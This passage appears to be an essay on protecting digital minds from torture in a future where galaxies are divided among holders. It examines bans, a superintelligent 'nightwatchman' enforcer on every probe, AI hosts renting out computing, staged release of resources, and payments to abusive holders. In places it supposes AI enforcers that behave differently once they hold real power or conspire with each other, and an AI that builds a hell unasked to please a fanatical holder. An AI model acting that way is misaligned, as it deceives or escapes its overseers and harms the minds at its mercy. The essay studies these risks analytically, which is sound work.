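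Careless holders might still cause most of the harm. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) suggests that settlers might spread wild animals to new planets, and that scientists might simulate evolution many times over, including all the creatures that die painfully soon after birth. AIs might also use learning programs that are similar enough to the pain circuits in animal brains to suffer. A ban on torture might not cover any of these cases, because nobody in them is trying to hurt anyone. Tomasik estimates that if humans or their descendants colonise space, there is about a 70 percent chance that they will cause more suffering than they prevent. His estimate leaves out happiness, so it does not mean that the future would be bad on balance.

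### How beings without legal standing fare

Farm animals are the closest existing case of inhabitants whom their rulers create and design. Breeders decide how many animals will exist, and have changed their bodies so much that many modern meat chickens grow too fast to walk properly. The animals live on their owners' property and cannot complain to a court. Most states have laws against animal cruelty, but these often make exceptions for farming. The main federal animal welfare law in the United States does not cover animals raised for food.

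International law does even less for animals. Cochrane and Cooke (2016), in *‘Humane Intervention’*, observe that its existing rules on animals concern endangered species or human health, and that no international body is responsible for protecting animals' basic rights. Nyilas, in *CITES and Animal Welfare*, calls this a "legal void" for individual animals. CITES is a treaty that restricts trade in endangered species.

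Foreigners who object to how a country treats its animals therefore usually have to rely on rules made for other purposes. When Canada and Norway challenged the European Union's ban on seal products, judges at the World Trade Organization accepted in 2014 that the EU could restrict the trade to protect public morals, so the case depended on how Europeans felt about the hunt. The same year, the International Court of Justice ordered Japan to revoke its permits for whaling in the Antarctic because the programme did not qualify as scientific research under a whaling treaty. Japan left the treaty in 2019 and began hunting whales commercially in its own waters.

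Cochrane and Cooke ask whether a state could ever be justified in using military force to protect animals in another country. They start from a theory of humanitarian intervention by the political theorist Simon Caney, which has four premises:

1. Intervention can sometimes work.
2. All individuals have interests and rights that matter morally.
3. Outsiders have a duty to help protect those rights.
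4. A state has no right to rule if it does not respect them.

Caney meant his four premises to apply to people. Cochrane and Cooke argue that they also hold for animals that can feel, since such animals have an interest in avoiding pain and staying alive. Americans alone kill more than nine billion land animals a year for food, and every other state permits abuses of the same kind. Cochrane and Cooke conclude that there is just cause to intervene in every state.

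Cochrane and Cooke do not recommend any of these wars. Most people have a stronger interest in staying alive than most animals do, because people make long-term plans and have closer psychological ties to their future selves. A war that risked human lives to save animals would therefore seldom be proportionate. They allow exceptions, such as stopping a mass killing of dolphins, or shutting down industrial slaughter at the risk of very few human lives. But they think no one could currently authorise even these, because no international body has the authority and every government that might act is guilty of the same abuses.

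Anyone who denies that animals have rights will reject the second premise, and holders could reject it for digital minds in the same way. If nearly every holder used such minds as cheap labour, none would be in a good position to condemn the others. Unlike chickens, some digital minds could describe their treatment in words, but a holder could train them to say they were content. Animals have gained some protection, but they had to wait until voters cared about them. The EU, for instance, banned the barest cages for laying hens from 2012.

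### Ruling without anyone's cooperation

A dictator needs people to guard prisons, collect taxes and fight rebels. Some past atrocities ended when rebels defeated the killers or moderates gained influence inside the regime. The holder of a share with AI workers and soldiers would not depend on the inhabitants, so they could not pressure the holder by striking, and there would be no human army to change sides. The AIs might refuse some orders, but only if someone had built them to do so.

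Revolt was already a weak check on the worst rulers. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay by David Althaus and colleagues, notes that internal protest overthrew none of history's most totalitarian regimes. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and foreign armies removed Hitler and Pol Pot. AI would make a larger difference to less secure regimes. With a loyal robot army, for example, the East German government might have survived 1989 without Soviet help.

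A holder who did not need people would also have less reason to enslave them. Leopold needed villagers to collect his rubber, and East Germany walled in its workers but let many pensioners leave. A holder with robots would lose nothing by letting unhappy inhabitants leave, but the same would be true of killing them.

### Distance, defence and time

Rescuing people from a distant share could take far longer than rescuing them from a state. India could rescue people in East Pakistan by marching across a border, but the nearest star to the Sun is a little over four light years away. If digital minds there ran a thousand times faster than human ones, they would experience more than 4,000 years before a call for help reached Earth, and at least as many again before rescuers could arrive. The delay would be longer for more distant shares. The expansion of the universe will eventually carry most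 galaxies so far apart that nothing could travel between them, so a holder who was out of reach by then would remain out of reach.

Even a nearby holder might be too dangerous to attack. Althaus and colleagues give North Korea as an example. Its economy is worth only about $30 billion a year, but it can threaten enough damage to deter much richer countries from intervening. They think future technology or the settlement of space could favour defenders even more. Outsiders who were unsure whether digital minds could suffer would also be less willing to commit resources to a rescue.

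But defence dominance would also keep decent holders safe from conquest by cruel ones, so a tyrant with one galaxy could not easily take a second by force. This protection would limit how far abuse could spread, but it would also make abuse much harder to end inside the tyrant's own share.

Time might not end the abuse either. Within weeks of Stalin's death in 1953, his successors announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners. Althaus and colleagues suggest that a future dictator might never die, because of medicine that prevents ageing or a working copy of the dictator's brain on a computer. A holder could also leave instructions for AIs to follow forever. Either would be a form of lock-in, an arrangement so durable that later generations cannot realistically change it.

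### Abundance, monitoring and early rules

Abundance should remove some of the oldest motives for atrocity, such as the desire for land, but perhaps not the most important ones. Althaus and colleagues sorted deaths from mass violence since 1800 by the motives of the killers. They attribute 69 percent of the deaths to fanatics and only 16 percent to non-fanatics. By their definition, fanatics are certain of their beliefs, regard their opponents as evil and will use any means against them. Two of the ten worst atrocities on their list had mainly other causes: greed in Leopold's Congo, and competition between states in the First World War.

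These categories depend heavily on judgment. Hitler was a fanatic who also wanted farmland in eastern Europe, so some of the deaths in the larger group also had material causes. Abundance might have prevented more of those deaths than the percentages suggest.

Althaus argues elsewhere that abundance could make fanaticism matter more, because once nobody has to worry about jobs or prices, the remaining disagreements may be about ultimate values. Dividing the future into shares is partly meant to deal with this, since people with opposed values would no longer have to fight over the same territory. It would work for a sect that only wanted to live apart, but someone whose values require punishing sinners could use a private galaxy to create sinners and punish them.

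Monitoring could be much better than it was in Pol Pot's Cambodia. A computer can log every program it runs, and AI inspectors could read all the logs. But digital torture would produce no refugees or mass graves, and a computer running it might look like any other from a distance. So inspectors would have to work inside the share, where a holder who controlled the hardware could falsify what they saw.

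The best time to set conditions on a share may be before anyone holds one, because future holders of galaxies still need other people to agree to the division. Latvia likewise needed other countries' agreement before it joined the Council of Europe. Leopold once needed foreign governments' agreement too, but they gave him what he wanted too early.

Early rules have two weaknesses. The digital minds they would protect do not exist yet, so they cannot take part in the negotiations. Permanent rules would also preserve the mistakes of whoever wrote them. If European governments had drawn up permanent rules for the world in 1700, they would almost certainly have allowed slavery.

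### How many people want others to suffer?

Very few people would say they want to torture anyone, but more seem willing to support torture as punishment. Althaus and colleagues surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and analysed the 1,084 who met their standards for attention and honesty. They asked whether people should create hell, if it did not exist, to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. Respondents counted as supporting eternal torture only if they agreed, said in answer to another question that the worst people should suffer unbearable pain forever, and said that at least 1 percent of humanity deserved such a fate.

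Between 11 and 14 percent of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan met all three conditions, compared with 19 to 25 percent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The figures were slightly lower when the researchers asked whether respondents would create such a system themselves, at 7 to 11 percent in the first group and 16 to 23 percent in the second.

Random clicking cannot explain all of this. Three of the seven answers to the question about hell counted as agreement, and "forever" was one of eleven options for duration, so a person answering at random would meet both conditions about 4 percent of the time. But someone who rushed through the survey choosing the most extreme answers would meet them every time. The samples also came from the internet and did not represent whole countries, and translation may have changed the meaning of some questions.

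Agreeing with a survey statement is also very different from building and running a hell. In both Christianity and Islam, final judgment belongs to God, and Althaus and colleagues expect most believers to regard a man-made hell as blasphemy. In their survey, respondents who wanted a hell scored somewhat higher on a test of sadism, but the correlation was only 0.25, where 1 would be a perfect match. Most of these respondents were probably expressing anger at murderers and tyrants.

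Even so, a small minority of them could matter. If eight billion people each held a share, 11 percent would be 880 million holders, and if one in a thousand of them acted on the belief, there would be 880,000 private hells.

Reflection and good advice might reduce the number. Althaus and colleagues doubt that this would work on fanatics, who may think that becoming a better person means becoming more devout and less forgiving. An AI that aimed to please such a holder might even build the hell without being asked, to make the world match the holder's scriptures. Advisers would help most if they were willing to tell holders unwelcome things.

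### Could abuse outweigh everything good?

In an online discussion in 2026, one writer argued that a future with cheap computing and weak rules would probably contain enormous amounts of torture, perhaps enough to make the future bad on the whole. The writer first supposed that a small local cluster of computers could run a million billion human-years of experience every second. A later correction put the limit for a football field of solar panels at about a thousandth of a human-year per second, which is lower by a factor of a billion billion.

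A thousandth of a year is about nine hours, so the football field could still support some 30,000 minds living at normal human speed. The correction matters a great deal for a sadist with a computer at home, but much less for the owner of a galaxy, because anyone who owned even a single star could reach the original figure. A billion billion football fields of solar panels would catch only 2 or 3 percent of the Sun's light.

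Another participant agreed that torture would happen if nothing prevented it, and hoped that any system for dividing the future would ban it. But this participant doubted that the torture would outweigh the good, expecting it to happen on a relatively small scale. That depends on how much of the future's resources go to abuse, and how bad the abuse is compared with the good the remaining resources could do.

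Suppose holders use a fraction *a* of all resources for abuse. Each unit put to good use adds *g* in value, and each unit used for abuse subtracts *h*. The total value is then (1 − *a*)*g* − *ah*, which is negative when *a* is greater than *g*/(*g* + *h*).

| Cost of an abused unit | Abuse that would cancel out the good | Holders needed, if each abuses a tenth of a share |
|---|---|---|
| *h* = *g* | 50 percent of resources | More than there are |
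| *h* = 9*g* | 10 percent | All of them |
| *h* = 99*g* | 1 percent | One in ten |

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) personally estimates that bad things such as suffering deserve about four to ten times the weight of good things such as happiness, after allowing for uncertainty about ethics. If a unit of resources could produce equal amounts of either, using somewhere between 9 and 20 percent of resources for abuse would cancel out the good produced by the rest.

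Humans' worst pains are probably more intense than their best pleasures. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution made them so, because a few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, while no single meal matters that much. Designers could narrow this gap in digital minds by giving them pleasures as intense as the worst torments.

A bigger problem is that decent holders might waste most of what they own. Many people would be happy with a single solar system and might leave the rest of their galaxies unused. If holders put only 1 percent of the unabused resources to good use, *g* would be a hundred times smaller, and with MacAskill's weights the break-even point would fall to between 0.1 and 0.25 percent.

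The survey gives a rough idea of whether abuse could reach that level. If 11 percent of equal holders each spent a tenth of their share on punishment, they would use 1.1 percent of all resources. That is far below the break-even point if the other holders use their shares well, but far above it if they waste 99 percent of them. If only one in a thousand of that 11 percent acted, and each used an entire share, the figure would be about 0.01 percent, and the total would stay positive even if the other holders wasted 99 percent. So the sceptic in the online discussion is probably right, unless cruel holders are common or the others do very little with their shares.

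A future with positive total welfare could still contain more suffering than has ever existed. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites an estimate that one star could support ten trillion trillion minds, tens of trillions of times the number of humans who have ever lived. The paper therefore distinguishes a future in which unhappy lives outnumber happy ones from one in which only a small fraction of lives are hellish, but that fraction contains far more suffering than all of Earth's history.

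Classical utilitarians, who add up happiness and subtract suffering, might accept the second kind of future if there were even more happiness elsewhere. But Sotala and Gloor note that many people believe no amount of happiness can make up for torture. On that view, no value of *h* is high enough, because a single tortured mind outweighs everything good in the other galaxies. People who think in terms of rights can object to adding up happiness and suffering across different minds, because the minds in a private hell get nothing from the happiness of strangers.

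## What rules have been proposed for every share, and could they be enforced?

*AI 2040* would ban torture and slavery in every share, but a ban alone would do little in a galaxy that outsiders cannot reach. Forethought has proposed sending an AI enforcer on every probe, so that it is in place before a settlement has a government or an army. The enforcer could protect inhabitants far better than the state system has protected people, but nobody could resist its power. The plan is therefore worth supporting only if people can build an enforcer that keeps to a short list of rules.

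### What would the bans cover?

The scenario's space supplement leaves the exact limits of the two bans open and says that even a superintelligent AI might have to reflect for some time to find them. It asks what exactly makes an experience negative, and whether to permit a painful one that is necessary for a very good life. Many people would accept a painful operation on those grounds. But the holder of a share could make the same claim about creatures designed to suffer for a century before a happy ending, and someone would have to judge whether that suffering was necessary.

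Existing legal definitions would work badly as rules for every share. The UN's torture convention covers severe pain inflicted deliberately, for a purpose such as punishment or extracting information, with the involvement of a public official. It excludes pain that results only from lawful punishment. If a share's holder makes its laws, a private hell for sinners might fall under that exception. The US Constitution's ban on slavery has a similar exception for people convicted of crimes.

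An AI might also cause suffering as a by-product. For example, it might predict how someone would react to a bereavement by simulating that person in such detail that the simulation grieved. Writers on AI call this "mindcrime", and one commenter on *AI 2040* complained that the supplement barely covers it.

Another commenter asked why negotiators would stop at two bans. The commenter argued that an AI wise enough to define torture for every possible mind could probably settle most other moral questions soon afterwards, so delegates could ask it what an ideal civilisation looks like before they divided anything. The commenter also thought the scenario treated this wisdom as an automatic result of superintelligence. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one of the scenario's writers largely agreed, conceding that making AIs good at philosophy may be very difficult and may not happen by default. The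 scenario relies mainly on having time to solve this problem, since people would spend years working with roughly human-level AIs before anyone built a superintelligence.

A poor definition would do more damage in a rule for every share than in national law, because it would apply everywhere. If an AI wrongly concluded that some kinds of digital mind cannot suffer, those minds would have no protection in any share. Negotiators could still write a useful ban without settling every hard case, just as the law against murder works well enough for most killings even though lawyers argue about borderline ones.

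### Should dogmatic groups receive galaxies?

The main dispute about the bans took place in July 2026, in the same discussion. The critic who objected to giving large parts of the universe to fanatics thought that rules against slavery and torture were far from enough, because even a galaxy without torture might contain far less of value than it could have. The defender suggested adding a right to leave, and argued that the obvious alternative was an all-out struggle over whose ideas would rule the future, whose winner might well create a worse future than a liberal division would.

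The defender would also have been surprised if settlers kept the same dogma for more than a few thousand years. Over much longer periods, the first settlers' beliefs would matter less than how their culture changed afterwards.

Another participant, apparently the computer engineer Wei Dai, asked what would stop people from using AI to prevent such change. A believer could tell an obedient assistant to keep them faithful. The assistant might then screen what the believer reads, answer each doubt as it came up and help raise the children. If some members of a congregation did this, others might follow to avoid looking half-hearted.

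The defender thought few people would do it, because they would need both strict orthodoxy and a strategic view of how AI will change the world. A follow-up comment replied that no strategy is needed, because among billions of believers, someone will give the instruction as soon as an assistant can carry it out, and others will imitate them. The follow-up is more convincing, since some people already avoid books and company that might weaken their faith, and an AI would help them do so more effectively. It is harder to guess how many would want the arrangement to last forever.

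The defender suggested a universal rule against permanent commitments by people who have little idea what they are giving up. An adult could satisfy that rule by taking a short course on the alternatives. The rule would not cover that adult's descendants, who would grow up with AI guardians and never make the commitment themselves. A ban on brainwashing might protect them, but the defender admitted that it would be harder to define, and any upbringing shapes what a child believes.

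Someone else suggested basing the rules on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, which AI researchers call coherent extrapolated volition. In a modest version, an AI would warn people whenever they would certainly wish later that it had. More ambitious versions would act on those later wishes. Many people object that a self who had thought for a thousand years might want things that seem alien today. The defender replied that the AI should act only where many simulated versions of the person's future agreed.

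The critic also doubted that leaving people alone had worked as well as the defender claimed, and pointed to the American withdrawal from Afghanistan in 2021, which left Afghan women under the Taliban. This is a fair example of the harm non-intervention can do, but it also counts against intervention, because the United States had fought there for twenty years and the government it supported fell before the last troops left. The critic would have preferred to hand the future to an aligned superintelligence, but accepted that this would be harder to win political support for. People alive today might insist on having some part of the universe, though perhaps not all of it.

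### An enforcer on every probe

*AI 2040*'s supplement mentions in passing that probes might carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI that would stop colonies from seizing space belonging to others. The name is Nozick's term for his minimal state. In August 2026, Forethought expanded the idea into a proposal that also covers suffering.

Forethought concludes that enforcement has to be local and has to prevent crimes rather than punish them, because galaxies are so far apart. It cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with communication delays of up to about three months, roughly the time a ship took from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. News between galaxies would take far longer, and neighbours who finally heard of a crime might strengthen their own defences rather than send an expedition.

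The nightwatchman would work as follows:

1. Every probe that leaves the solar system carries one. Departures might have to wait until people have thought carefully about its rules and technology is close to its limits.
2. The nightwatchman keeps enough power to defeat anyone in the new colony. It monitors the growth of industry, and ensures that any new superintelligence either shares its aims or cannot interfere with it.
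3. It stops probes from leaving the colony unless they carry a copy of it and obey any rules against wasteful races for territory.
4. It audits how the colony uses computers and other resources, or has a trusted delegate do so, and blocks forbidden activities.
5. It can enforce contracts between people in different star systems if they ask it to. It might also collect taxes for shared projects, such as scientific research.
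6. It accepts new rules from a legitimate authority. For example, everyone might vote to add a prohibition, or scientists might discover a new danger.

Its basic code would protect property and forbid creating astronomical suffering or destroying the universe. Destroying the universe may be physically possible. Some physicists think empty space could collapse into a different state, in a bubble that would expand at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Damon Binder, whom Forethought cites, puts the chance that an advanced civilisation could deliberately trigger such a collapse at about 25 percent.

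Outside this code, holders could govern as they wished. *AI 2040* has a similar arrangement for Earth. Alexander describes it in Astral Codex Ten as giving aligned AIs the "sovereignty layer" of government while humans keep the "policy layer". A president would still make day-to-day decisions, but an AI would control the nuclear missiles and refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup. A holder under a nightwatchman would be more like a German prince under the emperor than a modern state, except that even the strongest holder could not defeat the nightwatchman.

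Forethought wants the system to be so reliable that the expected number of failures, across all settlements and the whole future, is far below one. A billion galaxies with a million settled star systems each would need a million billion nightwatchmen, so each one's chance of ever failing would have to be far below one in a million billion. Nobody can build anything that reliable today, but Forethought hopes that backups, error correction and mathematically verified software will eventually make it possible. Preventing suffering could require less reliability than preventing the destruction of the universe, where one failure might kill everyone. A system that failed to stop torture in one settlement out of a million would still prevent nearly all of it.

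### Objections to the nightwatchman

Forethought itself raises the objection that the nightwatchman would be a form of lock-in. Rules that were too broad and too hard to change could stop moral progress. A cruel holder could find a way around rules that were too narrow, or rewrite rules that were too easy to change. Forethought is glad that no past government could fix its laws for ever, but thinks the nightwatchman may be close to the least lock-in that would avoid catastrophe.

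Identical nightwatchmen would also share any flaw. Suppose each design has a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw, independently of the others. If every settlement used the same design, there would be a 0.1 percent chance that all were in danger. If ten designs each guarded a tenth of the settlements, the chance of at least one flawed design would rise to about 1 percent, but that flaw would endanger only a tenth of them. Using several designs is therefore worse if one rogue settlement can destroy the universe. It makes more sense for protecting potential victims of torture, because the expected number of unprotected settlements stays the same and they would almost never all lose protection together.

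Putting three AIs of different designs in every star system and letting any two overrule the third might avoid the trade-off. With the same numbers, the chance that two or more would be flawed is about three in a million. But AIs built by similar methods could easily have the same flaws, and they might conspire.

A third objection is that enforcement would require extensive surveillance. The nightwatchman would have to detect superweapons, unauthorised launches and attempts to interfere with its monitoring, and Forethought thinks it might need to monitor every large industrial facility. Some people would consider life under that much supervision worse even if it never affected them. The nightwatchman could monitor greater dangers more closely, so that it missed a little tax evasion but caught almost every attempt to destroy the universe.

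Forethought also suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the universe's expansion has carried galaxies out of each other's reach. A disaster in one galaxy could not spread by then, and most of the lives in the universe's history might still lie ahead. But Forethought admits that this would not prevent suffering. The nightwatchmen would switch off just when no outsider could ever again reach the victims of a cruel holder. Protecting those victims would require a nightwatchman that stayed on permanently, and it could no longer receive new rules from outside after the galaxies separated.

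Forethought would not trust any present government with such power, since a system that finds terrorists can also find dissidents. It would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only its narrow code. Avi Parrack, whom Forethought quotes, thinks a good enough science of intelligence could provide these guarantees, perhaps by combining provably safe AIs with simpler automatic mechanisms. Researchers cannot yet prove such guarantees for a powerful AI.

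### Holders as tenants

In the 2026 online discussion about private torture, one participant suggested that superintelligent AIs could own the hardware and rent it out. Each person or group would control a slice of a larger system's computing power and use it mostly as they liked. The AI host would charge less for computations it valued and more for those it disliked, and tenants could move to another host if they objected to the terms. Tenants would need the host's permission to do anything very disruptive.

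The host would know what its own machines were running and could stop a program without sending an army. But higher prices alone would not protect anyone, because a rich sadist could pay 100 units for an hour of torture even if an hour of ordinary computing cost 10. Every host would have to refuse to run torture, since the sadist could move to any host that allowed it. The victims could not move, because they would be programs on the sadist's account, not tenants.

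Another participant doubted that several superintelligent hosts would stay at peace. People cooperate partly because they need each other's help and partly because they like to be liked, but an AI could copy itself whenever it needed help and might not care about being liked. The first participant replied that AIs could learn to predict one another, much as they learn about the rest of the world, and could set up incentives to keep agreements. If that failed and one host conquered the others, every tenant would live under a single ruler with nowhere else to go.

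### Releasing the resources in stages

Releasing the resources a tenth at a time, as *AI 2040*'s supplement suggests, would give people time to correct mistakes. It would also preserve some of the leverage that the European Union had over countries waiting to join. A holder caught abusing digital minds in the first century could lose future releases worth nine times their current holding, though after the last release there would be nothing left to withhold. If the second release came after a century, the third after a millennium, and each later one at ten times the previous date, the last would come after ten billion years. By then, most of the galaxies now within reach would be too far away to settle, unless probes had already been sent to hold them in trust.

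One critic of the scenario would allocate everything within 1,000 light years first and leave each further 1,000-light-year shell to a later competition or civic process. A reader warned that people could clone themselves to win more in later rounds. The critic proposed treating a person's clones as a single claimant.

The same critic would forbid people to sell their shares, mainly to prevent a permanent underclass. In the 1990s, ordinary Russians received vouchers for shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few owners had control. A ban could also make minimum rules safer, since a few owners with thousands of galaxies each could more easily dominate the body that wrote them.

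A reader of Forethought's proposal suggested starting much smaller, by giving everyone ten times their present resources, seeing what went wrong, and repeating the process. It would take about nine such steps to reach each person's portion of a Dyson swarm around the Sun. People would learn how recipients treat digital minds before anyone owned a star.

### Five ways enforcement could fail

Rules against atrocity have failed between states in five main ways. Governments argued about definitions, rulers hid what they were doing, nobody was willing to enforce the rules, governments enforced them mainly against their enemies, and offenders gained influence over the enforcer. The proposals deal with some of these failures much better than others:

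| | Bans alone | Nightwatchman | Hosts and tenants | Staged release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague definitions | Unsolved | One definition for everyone, right or wrong | Each host decides | Room to revise between stages |
| Hidden abuse | Unsolved | Mostly solved if audits include small computers | Mostly solved | Needs separate inspectors |
| No willing enforcer | Unsolved | Solved if the AI works as designed | Depends on what hosts value | Withholding is cheap, but ends with the last stage |
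| Selective enforcement | Likely | Unlikely, unless the rules contain exemptions | Likely, since hosts differ | Possible |
| Capture of the enforcer | No enforcer to capture | Unlikely if well built, disastrous if not | The host already has full control | Large holders could sway later rounds |

**Vague definitions** would matter less if the rules treated doubtful cases cautiously. When the judges in the Rohingya case disagreed about intent, they had to choose between convicting a state of genocide and clearing it. A nightwatchman could instead block a program that might involve torture and let the holder use the computer for something else. Blocking it by mistake would usually do the holder little harm, but allowing it by mistake could result in torture. A nightwatchman that blocked everything doubtful, though, could forbid harmless art and research, which is the overreach Forethought worries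 about.

**Hidden abuse** is the biggest weakness in Forethought's plan, because its thresholds are based on danger to neighbours. According to a footnote, very slow probes and those without self-replicating machines pose no threat and would not strictly need a nightwatchman. But a slow ship with a large computer could carry thousands of minds in torment. A system that monitored only large factories could also miss a solar farm the size of a football field, which might power about 30,000 minds. Forethought's code forbids only astronomical suffering, so torturing that many minds might be legal unless the code also included *AI 2040*'s complete ban on torture.

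Even a good audit can miss a lot at this scale. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could track down 98.5 percent of existing AI chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. An audit that missed 1.5 percent of the computing in a galaxy of a hundred billion stars would miss the equivalent of 1.5 billion stars. A nightwatchman should do better, since it would arrive before the first factory and would not have to search for computers already hidden.

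Many people died in Rwanda for **lack of a willing enforcer**, because foreign governments did not want to risk their soldiers. A nightwatchman would not have to risk soldiers or win elections, but people would first have to agree to build it. Even holders who cared nothing for digital minds would want protection from neighbours who might recklessly endanger the universe, so they might agree. Enforcing a ban on torture with the same machinery would then take little extra effort. Some holders might still refuse their support unless negotiators dropped the ban.

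**Selective enforcement** would be difficult for identical AIs with no allies or trading partners, but people could write favouritism into the code. The minority treaties of 1919 bound Poland but not the great powers that had demanded them. Holders who stayed near the Sun might similarly escape supervision, because the steps Forethought proposes begin with probes leaving the solar system. Its principle that every inhabited star system needs an enforcer would cover Earth too if people applied it there. Negotiators might also leave animals out, since every government now permits farming practices that a broad ban on cruelty would forbid.

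Capture is the worst danger, as the Fugitive Slave Act showed. The obvious target would be the process for giving the nightwatchman new rules. Forethought leaves open who would vote on those rules. If every digital mind had a vote, a holder could create enough of them to form a majority. If only holders voted, the minds most in need of protection would have no say, and a dogmatic majority could ban blasphemy in every galaxy. Restricting votes to a narrow list of subjects would reduce this danger, but mistakes in the list would be very hard to correct.

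Under *AI 2040*'s safeguards for its human-level AIs, AIs from different companies and countries would watch each AI's actions and report anything suspicious to human monitors, and people would regularly test the security. Engineers could add another protection by testing nightwatchmen in the same way before any left the solar system. The nightwatchmen might still behave differently once they held real power, and by then no human could overrule them.

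### The abusive holder under each proposal

Under bans alone, the holder who fills a distant galaxy with digital minds to torment them would be committing a crime, but could continue as before.

Staged release would delay the holder without stopping them. Someone entitled to two galaxies would start with a fifth of one, which is at least twenty billion stars. The threat of losing later releases might deter a holder who wanted more space, but it would not deter one content to torture with what they had. Starting with a tenfold increase over today's resources would be much safer, because inspectors might catch the holder while the victims were still few.

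Under the host-and-tenant system, the holder would not own the hardware. A decent host would refuse to run the minds, while an indifferent one might rent out as much computing as the holder could afford. The system would offer no protection if the abuser were itself a host.

A nightwatchman could stop the abuse, but it would have to check programs before they ran, including any that the holder had encrypted. If the minds ran a thousand times faster than human ones, an hour's delay would mean about six weeks of torment. The nightwatchman would also need a test for whether a program could suffer, because the holder would probably claim that the victims were only characters in a story.

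If the holder had already created the minds, stopping the program would leave the nightwatchman responsible for them. Deleting them would end their lives along with their pain. The nightwatchman could pause them with few resources, but it would need some of the holder's computers to give them a decent life, and Forethought's sketch does not say whether it could take those computers.

None of this would help if the holder had left before the rule took effect. A nightwatchman sent later might find the galaxy already fortified, and the neighbours could then do little except offer the holder something in return for stopping.

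## Could other holders pay an abusive holder to stop?

A payment could work if the neighbours care more about ending the abuse than the holder cares about continuing it, because some price will then suit both sides. But if other holders learn that the neighbours will pay, some may start abusing minds, or threaten to, for the money. Britain avoided this problem when it compensated slave owners in the 1830s, but people who bought the freedom of slaves in Sudan in the 1990s may not have.

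### A price that suits both sides

Suppose a holder would stop tormenting digital minds for anything worth more than 10 star systems. A thousand neighbours would each pay up to a tenth of a star system to end the torment, for a total of up to 100. Any payment between 10 and 100 benefits both sides. If the neighbours pay 30, the holder gains 20 and the neighbours gain 70. The victims also gain, although they had no say in the deal.

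Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill discuss such "moral trade" in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They argue that even if most people cared little about digital minds, a minority who did care could pay the rest to treat those minds well, as long as doing so cost little. Superintelligent advisers could find these deals and write contracts that nobody could break.

A deal could also give each side part of what it wants. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013), Tomasik imagines a contest for the future between people who want to preserve wild nature and people who want to end the suffering of wild animals. If each side has an even chance of winning everything, each can expect 50 percent of what it wants. They could instead agree to remove 60 percent of the suffering animals, starting with insects that nature lovers would hardly miss, and replace some of the others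 with robots that feel nothing. Tomasik thinks each side might then be certain to get about 60 percent of what it wants.

A cruel holder might use a payment of 30 star systems to hold many more victims, so the deal would have to cover everything the holder owned, including the payment. Some holders might also refuse to sell. Tomasik notes that people often become less willing to compromise on a sacred value when someone offers them money, though they may trade one sacred value for another. An offer of stars might insult a holder who punished sinners out of religious duty, but that holder might stop if the neighbours gave up something the holder considered blasphemous.

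The neighbours would also have to raise the payment. None of them would give 30 star systems alone for something worth a tenth of a system to them, and each would prefer the others to pay. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* suggests that even advanced AI might not solve this free-rider problem through voluntary contracts, because people might alter their minds to stop caring about the victims and so have no reason to contribute. A tax of 0.03 star systems each would raise the 30, but only if the neighbours had a government that could collect it.

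### When holders expect to be paid

Anyone willing to pay to prevent suffering is also a good target for extortion. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of Bob, who cares about animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not Bob pays, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice, whereas an ordinary trader who turns down a bad offer is no worse off than before.

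Suppose the earlier example includes a second holder who takes no pleasure in cruelty. Creating and tormenting the minds would use up 5 star systems' worth of this holder's resources. If nobody pays to stop such things, the holder would lose 5 and has no reason to start. If the neighbours are certain to pay 30, the holder gains 25. The holder would gain on average by starting whenever the chance of that payment is more than one in six.

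Suppose 10 holders out of 10,000 are cruel and another 1,000 are greedy. If nobody ever pays, only the 10 cruel holders torment minds. If the others always offer 30 star systems to each holder who torments minds or threatens to, all 10 stop, but the greedy holders make threats to get paid too, and the total payment rises from 300 star systems to 30,300. If talks with 2 percent of the greedy holders fail and those holders carry out their threats, 20 holders will torment minds instead of 10.

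Smaller payments would tempt greedy holders less. An offer of 11 would still satisfy the cruel holders, but a greedy holder who had to spend 5 first would do so only if they were more than 45 percent sure of being paid. Someone who only makes a threat, however, spends almost nothing until the neighbours refuse.

If the neighbours refuse to pay, a greedy holder gains nothing by going ahead with the abuse, so they might not believe the threat. The holder could make it believable by building an AI that would carry it out automatically. The neighbours could likewise bind themselves never to pay, which should deter anyone who hears about it in time. But if both sides had already bound themselves, the abuse would happen even though nobody wanted it.

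Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that such failures could destroy most of the future's value even if they used only a small fraction of its resources, because on many moral views bad things count for more than good ones. People with the best values might also lose most of what they owned, since they would be the least willing to make threats themselves. Moorhouse and MacAskill are unsure whether everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or whether it would last. They have not studied the problem in depth, and others have published little about it, partly for fear of giving people ideas.

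### What Britain paid for

Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act in August 1833 and granted slave owners £20 million. That was about 40 percent of the Treasury's annual income, or 5 percent of GDP, according to The Conversation's *Tory MPs' historic family links to slavery raise questions about Britain's position* (2023). The owners included planters and bankers, but also clergymen and widows in Britain who had inherited an interest in an estate, according to Findmypast's *Legacies of British Slavery*.

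The act freed more than 800,000 people and paid them nothing. It also let the owners keep them at work without pay for up to six more years, as "apprentices", according to Anson and Bennett's *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835–43* (2022). Only children under six were exempt. Apprenticeship ended early, in 1838. The act also excluded some territories, including India, according to Full Fact's *This is what we know about the government loan*.

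The payment did not give owners a reason to enslave more people. They could not legally import anyone, because Britain had already banned the slave trade. Officials also had registers of enslaved people from before abolition, so an owner could not easily claim payment for people who did not exist. The National Archives' *1833 Abolition of Slavery Act and compensation claims* describes these registers.

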